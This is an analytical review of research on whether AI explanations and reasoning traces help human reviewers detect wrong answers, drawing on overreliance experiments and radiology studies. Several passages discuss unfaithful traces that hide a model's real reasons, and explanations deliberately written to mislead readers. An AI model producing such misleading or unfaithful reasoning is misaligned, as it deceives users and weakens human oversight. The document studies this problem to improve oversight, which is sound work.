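Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He thought the evidence was weak and feared that opponents of any policy would accuse officials of pretext and demand their internal documents. *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law* (2020) also argues that the decision was wrong, because the best reading of the APA does not forbid pretextual justifications.

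Thomas's worry about endless litigation is reasonable, and it helps explain why the exception is narrow. But a contrived reason does damage even if it would justify the decision on its own. Judges and the public assessed the citizenship question by its usefulness for voting rights and did not examine the actual purpose, whatever it was. A contrived reason also gives people little basis for predicting what the official will do next, so it undermines the commitment Schauer thought reason-giving creates.

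### When a reviewer can ignore the cause

Someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right can often use unfaithful reasoning. The after-the-fact proof of the integral played no part in producing DeepSeek's answer, but if every step is valid, the answer is correct. The planted hints all pointed to wrong options, so any argument for one of those options had to contain a false or unsupported step, unless the answer key was mistaken. A reviewer able to find that step could reject the answer without knowing about the hint.

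Checking the steps is less useful when the trace omits a real reason for the answer. A model that ranks job applicants might favor those from certain universities. Its trace could cite real strengths and legitimate criteria for each applicant it prefers, and every sentence might be true. The bias would show up only in comparisons with similar applicants from other universities. Researchers can test for it by changing an applicant's university and running the model again, but a reviewer with one ranking and one trace cannot.

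The trace can still help if the improper influence happens to appear in it. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that imperfectly faithful reasoning may be very informative for monitoring. A trace in which no such influence appears is harder to interpret. Suppose an improper influence determines 10% of a model's answers and never appears in the traces for the other 90%. If it appears in 70% of the traces for the answers it determined, an answer whose trace omits it has about a 3% chance of having been determined by it. If it appears in only 25%, that chance is nearly 8%, close to the original 10%, so its absence from a trace provides little reassurance.

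Many decisions fall between proof and pure preference, because good reasons support them without settling them. The appeal that Spamann and Klöhn used was probably one of these, since experienced judges disagreed about it. A higher court that asked only whether the reasoning was adequate might have accepted opinions on both sides, so the judge's reaction to the defendant could have decided the case. The more outcomes a reviewer would accept as adequately reasoned, the more it matters what caused the choice.

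Even when used only to check correctness, unfaithful reasoning can direct the reviewer's attention to the wrong place. If a model follows a professor's mistaken suggestion on a chemistry question, a faithful trace would prompt the reviewer to ask whether the professor is right, while an unfaithful one might offer pages of chemistry instead. The typical trace in Young's study ran from about 800 to 3,800 tokens, depending on the model, and a busy reviewer could give up before reaching the error.

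The reply is that a complete argument for a wrong answer must fail somewhere, so misdirection slows the reviewer down but can't make the argument valid. That works for a proof or a calculation if the reviewer checks every step. It works less well when the reasoning depends on a selection of facts, because each sentence can be accurate, as in a police affidavit, while the fact that would change the decision is missing. The reviewer then also needs to see what the model was given. In the chemistry example, reading the prompt would be enough.

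## Did earlier AI explanations reduce overreliance?

Researchers tested AI explanations on human reviewers before language models routinely wrote out their reasoning. In most of these experiments, the AI was a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, such as genuine and fake hotel reviews. Its explanation was usually a set of highlighted words or a list of the factors that most influenced its answer. Researchers hoped people would notice when those words or factors were a poor basis for the answer and reject it.

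Many early studies seemed to show that explanations helped, because people who saw an AI's prediction and explanation did better than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Anything that made people accept more of the AI's answers would have improved their results, and they would have done best by accepting them all.

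The same problem affects a study in which Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Bansal and colleagues report that people were off by an average of $331,000 without the model and $232,000 with it, while the model alone was off by $200,000. The final version of the study, published in 2021, also compared people who could see the model's workings with people who used the same model but could not. Those who could see them were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

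### An AI no better than its reviewers

Bansal and colleagues chose 50 beer reviews, 50 book reviews and 20 questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) on which the AI did about as well as unaided people. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. They recruited 1,626 people and had about 100 in each condition after screening. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, software highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT questions, one of the researchers wrote a one- or two-sentence argument for the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

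The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% of the time when the AI's choice was also explained. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations led people to agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

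On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's choice made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people judged correctly on their own, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who had seen several obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less.

Confidence scores were a demanding comparison because people already have reason to be careful when the score is low. Adding explanations to the scores had no measurable benefit, but the experiment does not show whether explanations would have helped people who saw only the answer.

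### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people accept wrong answers partly because checking them is not worth the trouble. Their account is verbal, but it amounts to a simple inequality. Let p be the chance, in the reviewer's estimate, that the AI is wrong, and let B be what the reviewer gains by catching a wrong answer. Checking is then worth about pB. The reviewer can check by doing the whole task, at a cost in effort of T, or by going through the explanation, at a cost of E. The explanation turns someone who would have accepted the answer unread into someone who checks it only if

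E < pB < T

If T is less than pB, the reviewer would have done the task anyway. If E is more than pB, the reviewer accepts the answer with or without the explanation.

They tested this account with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI picked the correct exit 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, and when the AI was wrong, the highlighted line went through a wall. Suppose someone expects the AI to be wrong a fifth of the time and values catching a mistake at 50 cents, so pB is 10 cents. Solving a small maze might take 2 cents' worth of effort, solving a large one 30 cents' worth, and following a highlighted line 4 cents' worth. The line would make checking worthwhile in the large maze but make no difference in the small one, which the person would have solved anyway.

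These costs are invented, but the results mostly fit the pattern:

| Maze | Explanation | Overreliance compared with seeing only the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | Highlighted route | No clear change |
| Medium (25 × 25) | Highlighted route | No clear change |
| Hard (50 × 50) | Highlighted route | Lower |
| Any size | Written directions | No clear change |

The written directions listed every step ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They gave the same information as the highlighted line, but a reader had to trace them through the maze one word at a time, so E was much higher. In another version, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, even in the hard mazes.

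Changing B also affected overreliance. In an experiment with hard mazes, 114 people earned a bonus of 1 cent for each correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when the bonus was larger. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, the larger bonus raises the expected value of checking an answer from 0.2 cents to 10 cents.

The results from medium mazes fit this account least well. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that highlights would reduce overreliance there, and when they found no clear reduction, they suggested that the mazes were not hard enough. That may be true, but the account is difficult to refute if any maze that shows no effect can be called too easy. A later experiment measured the value of explanations more directly, by asking people how much pay they would give up to have one. They gave up about 17 more credits out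 of 100 for highlights in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. So people did find highlights useful in medium mazes, even though highlights had not clearly reduced overreliance there.

The inequality also doesn't explain why the explanations of beer reviews and LSAT answers increased overreliance. An explanation that is too much trouble to check should leave overreliance unchanged. The most likely reason for the increase is that an explanation can lower p. Someone who sees that the AI has reasons may think it less likely to be wrong, and so less worth checking, without having examined those reasons.

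An experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues in 2019 supports this idea. They gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended meals with a real explanation, one with no information, or none at all. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. The groups were small and trust was self-reported, so the experiment cannot show that people would have accepted more bad recommendations. But an empty explanation can't make checking any easier, so any effect it has must come from its presence.

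Vasconcelos and colleagues removed features that might encourage trust, such as a name or personality for the AI. Their written directions also only listed turns in a maze, which gave people little argument to be persuaded by. This may be why the directions didn't help but did no harm, while a well-phrased argument for a wrong LSAT answer did harm.

### Explanations that let the reader verify the answer

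*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. The analogy is to mathematical problems that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long time to find out whether three colors are enough to color a network so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a proposed coloring by looking at each link.

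Whether highlighted text passes this test depends on the question. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying he was born in Ulm is enough to answer it. If the question is whether a film review is favorable, a highlighted sentence praising the special effects isn't enough, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The reader still has to read the whole review, which was the original task, so E in the inequality is no lower than T.

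Fok and Weld sorted 29 tests of AI explanations from earlier research by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. It did in only five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw just the AI's answer and confidence also did better than either alone. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves when the results were already known, and it is easier to decide that an explanation allowed verification when it is known to have helped.

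Some of the tasks in the list were predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend or a borrower would repay. No explanation can verify such a prediction, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the AI nor the reviewer can know. Even mazes allow only partial verification. A line through a wall shows that the AI's route is wrong, but another route to the same exit may exist. If the question were which exit has the shortest route, a valid route to one exit would not answer it. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit. An explanation that covers only the chosen option leaves out the alternatives, as NHTSA's statement on seatbelts did when it did not discuss requiring airbags alone.

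On this view, faithfulness matters little when someone is judging a single answer, as with the after-the-fact proof of the integral. Nobody could check an answer using a list of a large model's numerical weights, even though the list would be faithful. Vasconcelos and colleagues complement Fok and Weld's account of whether an explanation lets the reader check the answer by asking whether the reader will bother to do so.

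Fok and Weld also object to calling every accepted mistake overreliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They are right that a single accepted mistake is not evidence of bad judgment, but the rate of accepted mistakes is still informative if researchers compare it across conditions with the same AI and questions.

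### Language models that defend their answers

A language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations on 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from "Theta", a fictional AI that was right half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

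The researchers had ChatGPT write the paragraphs by asking it why a given answer was correct, using the same prompt for right and wrong answers. The experiment therefore tested after-the-fact explanations rather than reasoning traces. The table shows the shares of answers that people accepted, with discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias (c) calculated from those shares.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
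|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination, d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Acceptance bias, c | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report that the difference was significant. People who saw an explanation were also more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, whether the answer was right or wrong.

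Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. They were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and a reader who opened one could often find the correct answer. But 189 of the 308 people never opened any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Those who opened one may already have been more careful. They also spent about twice as long on the question. Everyone received the same $3.75 however well they did, so most people had little reason to make the effort.

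Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Fok and Weld would expect this difference, because a reader can refute the Brazil answer using only the numbers in the explanation. But there were only three such questions, so something else about them may explain part of the difference.

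*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations written to mislead. 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict on whether the headline was true or false and could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdicts, while others also saw an explanation for each.

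Wrong verdicts misled people even without explanations. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72 points. For false headlines, explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less convincing than those that did, so some readers probably noticed the faulty logic. The difference was not significant for true headlines.

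MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes the AI-generated texts it tested as reasoning, but they too were after-the-fact explanations. The researchers had an older model, GPT-3, complete sentences beginning "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", then selected the better results. The experiment is therefore a good test of what a determined deceiver could do, but a poorer guide to a model's ordinary mistakes.

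The study's best-known claim is that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers did not preregister the comparison and based it on how far people moved along the scale. Someone who first gives a true headline a 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one. Deceptive explanations may therefore have had more effect simply because many people started out roughly right.

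An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also included trivia questions, which brought the total to 1,192 participants. One example treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The main results do not depend on the trivia, but the mistake matters to anyone citing the larger number of participants.

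### Pooled results from hundreds of experiments

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Seeing an explanation made no significant difference to how well people performed with the AI, and the researchers suggested that the field should pay less attention to explanations. Gains when the AI was right and losses when it was wrong could still have cancelled out in that average, as they did for the beer reviews.

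The same team reached a more favorable result two years later. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 it had 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI improved people's performance more in studies where it gave an explanation than in studies where it did not (p = 0.002).

This does not prove that explanations now work. Studies with explanations may differ from the others in their tasks, participants or AI models. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and they tested several such factors without correcting for the number of tests. Most importantly, the result measures improvement over people working alone, so it has the weakness that Bansal and colleagues found in the early studies. When the AI is better than its users, an explanation that merely makes them accept more of its answers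 will improve their performance. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI still scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on average than the better of the two alone.

Neither meta-analysis separates cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. They can show whether explanations are associated with better results overall, but not whether explanations reduce overreliance.

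### Do long experiments make people careless?

The experiments themselves may encourage overreliance. In 2023 Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues pointed out that, unlike in many real decisions, participants typically make a long series of similar decisions, which may make them complacent. They compared several study designs and found some signs that the common ones encourage overreliance, but called for more research to establish how much.

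The objection fits some of the evidence. Participants in the study by Bansal and colleagues judged 50 reviews in a row at about 17 seconds each, and those given easy and medium mazes completed 30 mazes after their training. The objection fits Kim and colleagues' experiment less well, because people there answered only eight questions on different subjects in about 15 minutes, and explanations still made them accept more wrong answers. Some reviewers also normally make long runs of similar decisions, including the Utah judges who approve warrants in three minutes. If repetition makes people careless, laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for someone who consults an AI once a week, but not for someone who approves its answers all day.

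## Do non-experts shown a model's reasoning judge its answers better?

Most explanations in those earlier experiments came from classifiers or from models told to defend a fixed answer. Five experiments from 2025 and 2026 instead gave people recruited online a model's step-by-step reasoning, or a text meant to resemble it. Three had a comparison group that saw only the answer, so they can test whether the reasoning helped. The other two gave everyone some reasoning and varied its quality, so they are better for learning which flaws readers notice.

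### Answers that readers can't work out for themselves

The study by Palod and colleagues comes closest to the reviewer's position, because participants had to accept or reject answers to problems that most of them could not solve. The paper gives each group's accuracy and the share of right answers it accepted (H). The share of wrong answers it accepted (F) follows from these, because the AI was right on exactly half of the problems:

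accuracy = ½(H + 1 − F), so F = H + 1 − 2 × accuracy

For people who saw the trace, F is 0.760 + 1 − 2 × 0.604, or about 55%. The same calculation for the other groups gives these results:

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary | Argument for the answer | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, H | 60.9% | 76.0% | 64.6% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, F | 53.3% | 55.2% | 52.2% | 58.4% | 46.9% |
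| Discrimination, d′ | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Acceptance bias, c | −0.18 | −0.42 | −0.21 | −0.44 | −0.19 |

The abstract calls traces and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The figures for the trace don't fit this description well, because it raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. The abstract also says that only seeing arguments on both sides genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the trace roughly tripled discrimination, bringing it to about the same level as in the group that saw both sides, and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly.

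The trace increased acceptance bias, making people more willing to say yes, while the two-sided text barely changed it. People who read the two-sided text also accepted wrong answers least often. Someone who approves drug doses would therefore prefer the two-sided text, even though the two groups were equally accurate.

Two other statements in the paper conflict with its own figures. The introduction says that traces significantly increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But false trust was 41.9% with the trace and 47.3% with the answer alone. The paper also says that only the two-sided text made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Showing people the summary also did both, though by small margins.

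The paper's questions about helpfulness give better evidence of persuasion. After each verdict, people were asked whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages imply that when people found the reasoning helpful, they accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones. When they did not, they accepted about 53% and 22%. So people who found the reasoning helpful accepted answers almost regardless of whether they were right, and most of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from people who did not find it helpful. This split is hard to interpret because people rated the reasoning after giving their verdict. Someone who had already decided that the answer was wrong may have called the reasoning unhelpful for that reason.

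People also misjudged which text reflected the model's reasoning. In 56.5% of cases, they found the trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. This was the lowest rate of any text. The one-sided argument had the highest rate, 83.0%, even though a different model had written it afterwards.

Each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, and the paper reports no significance tests. The gap between H and F was 13 points wider with the trace than without it. If every judgment were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 19 points either way. The real margin is probably larger because each person made eight judgments. The study therefore gives weak evidence that full traces help, and no good evidence that they make people accept more wrong answers.

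### When the reader knows something the model does not

Many real reviewers have information that the model wasn't given. For example, a manager who has met a job candidate may have noticed something that isn't in the file. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning makes people use such knowledge less.

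In their preregistered experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience. In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which counted most in the formula that determined whether hiring the candidate was correct. The AI was not given this score, and participants knew that. Participants judged 20 candidates in each half, using ten past decisions as a guide. For each candidate, they decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision and were not told between rounds whether they had been right.

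One group saw only the recommendation, after a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". A second group also saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw a longer version with three lines of argument.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first half | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, second half | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from first half to second | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

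Everyone relied on the AI less once they had the extra score, but people who saw reasoning adjusted less, and their accuracy improved less. Both differences in accuracy gain were statistically significant. The length of the reasoning made little difference to agreement.

The effects are small. A four-point difference in agreement is less than one candidate in 20, and the largest loss in accuracy gain, 3.2 points, is about two thirds of one decision. Even that loss probably overstates the harm. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI was better than the participants and following it made sense, so people who saw reasoning gained less partly because they started from a higher level. The paper does not report agreement separately for right and wrong recommendations, so H and F are unknown.

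Having to decide alone first did not prevent the effect. It may have reduced it, but there was no group that skipped this step.

The researchers had a model rewrite the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro before showing it to participants. For the long version, they told the model to give three reasons that support the final decision, written as if "figuring things out in the moment". The result was close to an after-the-fact explanation in the style of live reasoning, without the doubts and false starts of a real trace.

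In one example, a candidate scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. According to the brief text, the company had rejected someone with the same experience and a much better education, so hiring this candidate would be hard to justify. That is true, but the ten past cases also included a person with scores of 4 and 2 who was hired and a person with 4 and 4 who was not. This pattern makes little sense unless something other than education and experience mattered. Participants could have worked out what it was from the personality scores, but the brief text did not indicate that the past decisions were inconsistent.

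### When readers solve the problem themselves

Fernandes and colleagues asked 559 people to answer ten LSAT reasoning questions with help from a chatbot. The participants solved problems instead of approving answers, and they could ask the chatbot follow-up questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models were right exactly half the time.

The cleanest comparison in the study is between two groups that used the same model, GPT-5. People who saw only the chatbot's answer got 6.18 questions right on average, and people who also saw a summary of its reasoning got 6.11. The margin of error on this difference is about 0.3 questions, so a large benefit from the summary is unlikely. But the summary raised trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale.

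People who saw a full trace got only 5.46 questions right. They trusted the AI about as much as the summary group did. All three groups guessed that they had answered about eight questions correctly, so the trace group overestimated its score the most.

The cause of the lower score is less clear, because the trace group differed in two other ways. GPT-5 does not reveal its full reasoning, so this group used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. It scored the same as GPT-5 on the ten questions, but its style and mistakes may have differed. The trace group also had to press a button to see the model's final answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have encouraged people to think for themselves, which would make the harm from traces look smaller than it is. That is possible, but someone who read a long trace and never pressed the button may also have missed the model's clearest advice.

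Participants' comments suggest they used the trace in very different ways. About 35% of the trace group described the chatbot as their main source of answers, while about 21% said they had formed their own answer first and then compared it with the reasoning. One person complained that the responses were "so incredibly long", and another asked the chatbot to shorten them. If people followed the model more often, we would expect their scores to fall towards the model's own score of five. But the paper does not separate the questions the model got right from those it got wrong, so confusion could also explain the drop.

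Participants had little financial reason to catch the model's mistakes. They expected a bonus of 40 pence if they correctly guessed their own score, and nothing extra for correct answers.

### Readers find contradictions more easily than omissions

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in a model's reasoning about moral questions to find out which mistakes readers notice. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by the model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable.

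The researchers began with reasoning that two annotators had checked and found sound. They then created three kinds of flaw:

- an omission, by deleting a step that the verdict depended on and smoothing over the gap
- a contradiction, by rewriting a step so that it conflicted with the rest
- an invention, by adding a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description

Participants judged whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". They flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the inventions, but only 39% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound reasoning, so they flagged omissions only about 24 points more often than sound reasoning.

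Omissions are hard to find because nothing on the page is false. Readers have to think of the missing step themselves, as with the airbags-only rule in *State Farm*. The wording of the question probably lowered the figure too, because participants might reasonably not count a missing step as an "error", especially if it seemed too obvious to mention.

Tests on models support this second explanation. When the researchers asked a model the same general question, it found 31% of the omissions. When given definitions of the three flaws, it found 79%, with no increase in false alarms. When told to look specifically for missing premises, it found 90% but also flagged half of the sound reasoning. Park and colleagues did not try the more specific questions on people.

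Omissions were also the most common flaw in reasoning that six models produced without any tampering. The paper reports omissions in roughly 56–68% of the reasoning it examined, but when the researchers ran one of the models, GPT-5.2, on 50 scenarios, they found a flaw of any kind in only 23% of cases. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the ranking of flaws is safer to rely on than the rates.

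People were more suspicious of the reasoning when the model's verdict was wrong, as judged by the labels in the researchers' dataset:

| Share of reasoning that people flagged | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Invention | 51% | 78% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |

Most of this difference arose because people were more willing to call any reasoning flawed when they disagreed with the verdict. They did not become much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. They flagged reasoning with omissions more often than sound reasoning, by 27 points when the verdict was right and 21 points when it was wrong. For contradictions, the gaps were 51 and 55 points.

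Some of the false alarms may have been justified, though. Reasoning that leads to a wrong moral verdict probably contains a mistake, even if annotators found no omission, contradiction or made-up claim in it.

The same pattern makes it harder to rely on reasoning to help readers catch a model's less obvious mistakes. Readers looked most closely when they already disagreed with the answer, which is when they needed the least help. When they agreed with it, they missed more than two thirds of the omissions and nearly half of the contradictions.

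Sound reasoning did not persuade people to accept verdicts they disliked. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 5.86 for right verdicts with sound reasoning and 2.54 for wrong ones. Most people have their own moral views to compare with the model's, unlike a high-school graduate faced with a difficult integral. But everyone in this experiment saw reasoning with the verdicts, so we can't tell how much it changed their opinions.

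### Confident wording and flaws that do not change the answer

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". People flagged an error 50% of the time when the tone was hesitant, 47% when it was neutral and 41% when it was confident. They conclude that a confident tone makes people less likely to detect errors. But these averages appear to include responses to sound reasoning, because people flagged about 58% of the flawed reasoning overall, which is higher than all three averages. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. Tone had no clear effect on agreement or trust.

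A smaller experiment did find that stated confidence affects whether people accept an answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions, each with a model's answer and reasoning. People accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a statement of confidence, 91% with no such statement, and 84% when it ended with an expression of doubt. The researchers had assigned these statements regardless of whether the reasoning was sound, so the statements could not help people judge the answers.

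A fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants found explanations more useful when the model's answer was correct, but also when the model was highly certain.

Sun and colleagues also planted flaws in half of the reasoning, and acceptance of the answers fell from 94% to 86%. The flaws did not change the answers. In their example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning first places Miami in California, then places it on the Atlantic and reaches the correct answer, no. A person could notice the mistake and still be right to accept the answer, so the experiment does not measure overreliance. It also had no group without reasoning, so it cannot support the paper's claim that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing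 none.

The Miami example is artificial, but models do reach right answers through bad reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on synthetic grade-school mathematics, where a program could check every step. Right answers did not reliably come with valid traces, and the mismatch grew on problems harder than those in training. The researchers trained some models on traces in which they had shuffled a tenth of the words in certain sentences. These models were nearly as accurate as models trained on normal traces, but none of their traces passed the check. If this also happens in larger models, a reader who correctly spots a flaw in a trace may still be wrong to reject the answer.

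Finding flaws and judging answers are therefore separate skills. Lim and colleagues tested error-finding only on the 27 problems, out of 140 tried, that the model had answered correctly. They found more false alarms with the structured formats that people preferred. Their results are useful for someone who has to correct the working, but they don't show how often the same reader would approve a wrong answer.

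### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies may come from differences in how well participants could judge answers without the reasoning. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues were barely better than chance when they saw only an answer, so even a hard-to-read trace could help. Participants in the hiring experiment had a score that was more informative than anything in the AI's text. The LSAT participants were in between. They did better than the model's five out of ten, so they must have correctly answered some questions that it got wrong. Following the model's reasoning could take time away from their own.

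Palod and colleagues found a similar difference within their study. Before seeing each answer, people said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table shows how often they then judged the AI's answer correctly.

| | Answer only | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 61.7% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 58.9% |

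Seeing the trace seems to have helped people who were unsure and hurt those who thought they already knew the answer. These subgroups are small and self-selected, so this explanation is tentative.

A newer study casts some doubt on the idea that unsure readers benefit. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which AI advisers argued for true or false claims. When people lacked confidence in their own view, the advisers were just as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. The same was true when people saw only fixed hints rather than having a conversation. The trace may have done better because a derivation, in which each line should follow from the one before, is easier to check than an adviser's argument. But the benefit in the smaller study may also have been due to chance.

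In the four experiments, people learned to tell a reliable adviser from an unreliable one only when they were explicitly told the right answers. Without that feedback, they found an adviser that had been wrong on every earlier question as persuasive as one that had always been right. This fits the book-review results in the study by Bansal and colleagues, where people also received feedback. Participants in the hiring experiment received none, and many reviewers at work don't either.

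The texts differed as well. DeepSeek R1's trace included doubts and repeated checks, which give a reader some idea of where the model might have gone wrong. The hiring experiment cut most of these and kept the reasons in favor. In Palod and colleagues' tests, the summary improved discrimination less than the full trace did, possibly because it left out useful signs of error. Summaries seem to have done better than traces in the LSAT results, but the trace there came from a different model.

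Finally, the results depend on the kind of mistake the model makes. Suppose that 80% of the traces for wrong answers contain a flaw, as do 30% of those for right answers, and that readers reject an answer whenever they think they have found one. These shares are invented, but the detection rates are from Park and colleagues. Readers would then accept 68% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones if every flaw were a contradiction, compared with 77% and 65% if every flaw were an omission. Their d′ would be about 0.7 with contradictions and 0.35 with omissions.

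Two experiments could therefore have different results on whether reasoning helps, even with the same kind of reader, equally long reasoning and equally accurate models. The hiring experiment was an extreme case of omission, because every recommendation ignored personality fit. Participants knew this, but the text contained no false sentence to remind them.

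## Does shown reasoning help experts and professional screeners?

A radiologist should find it easier to spot an AI's faulty reasoning than participants in the hiring experiment did, because the radiologist has the patient's scan and years of training, while the participants had one extra score to compare with the AI's text. Much of the evidence on professionals comes from medicine, where researchers usually know the correct diagnosis and can tell whether the AI's advice was right.

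The most favorable result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 US radiologists each read 20 real cases, with a short patient description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and typed in a diagnosis for each case. One group worked alone, and three had help from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The first of these three saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification. The third saw about 190 words of step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis.

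Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. The paper concludes that reasoning "helps physicians to identify and correct potential errors" in the model's predictions. In the table, "followed" means that the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's, or matched the first one when the model listed five.

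| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed right diagnoses, correctly explained | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
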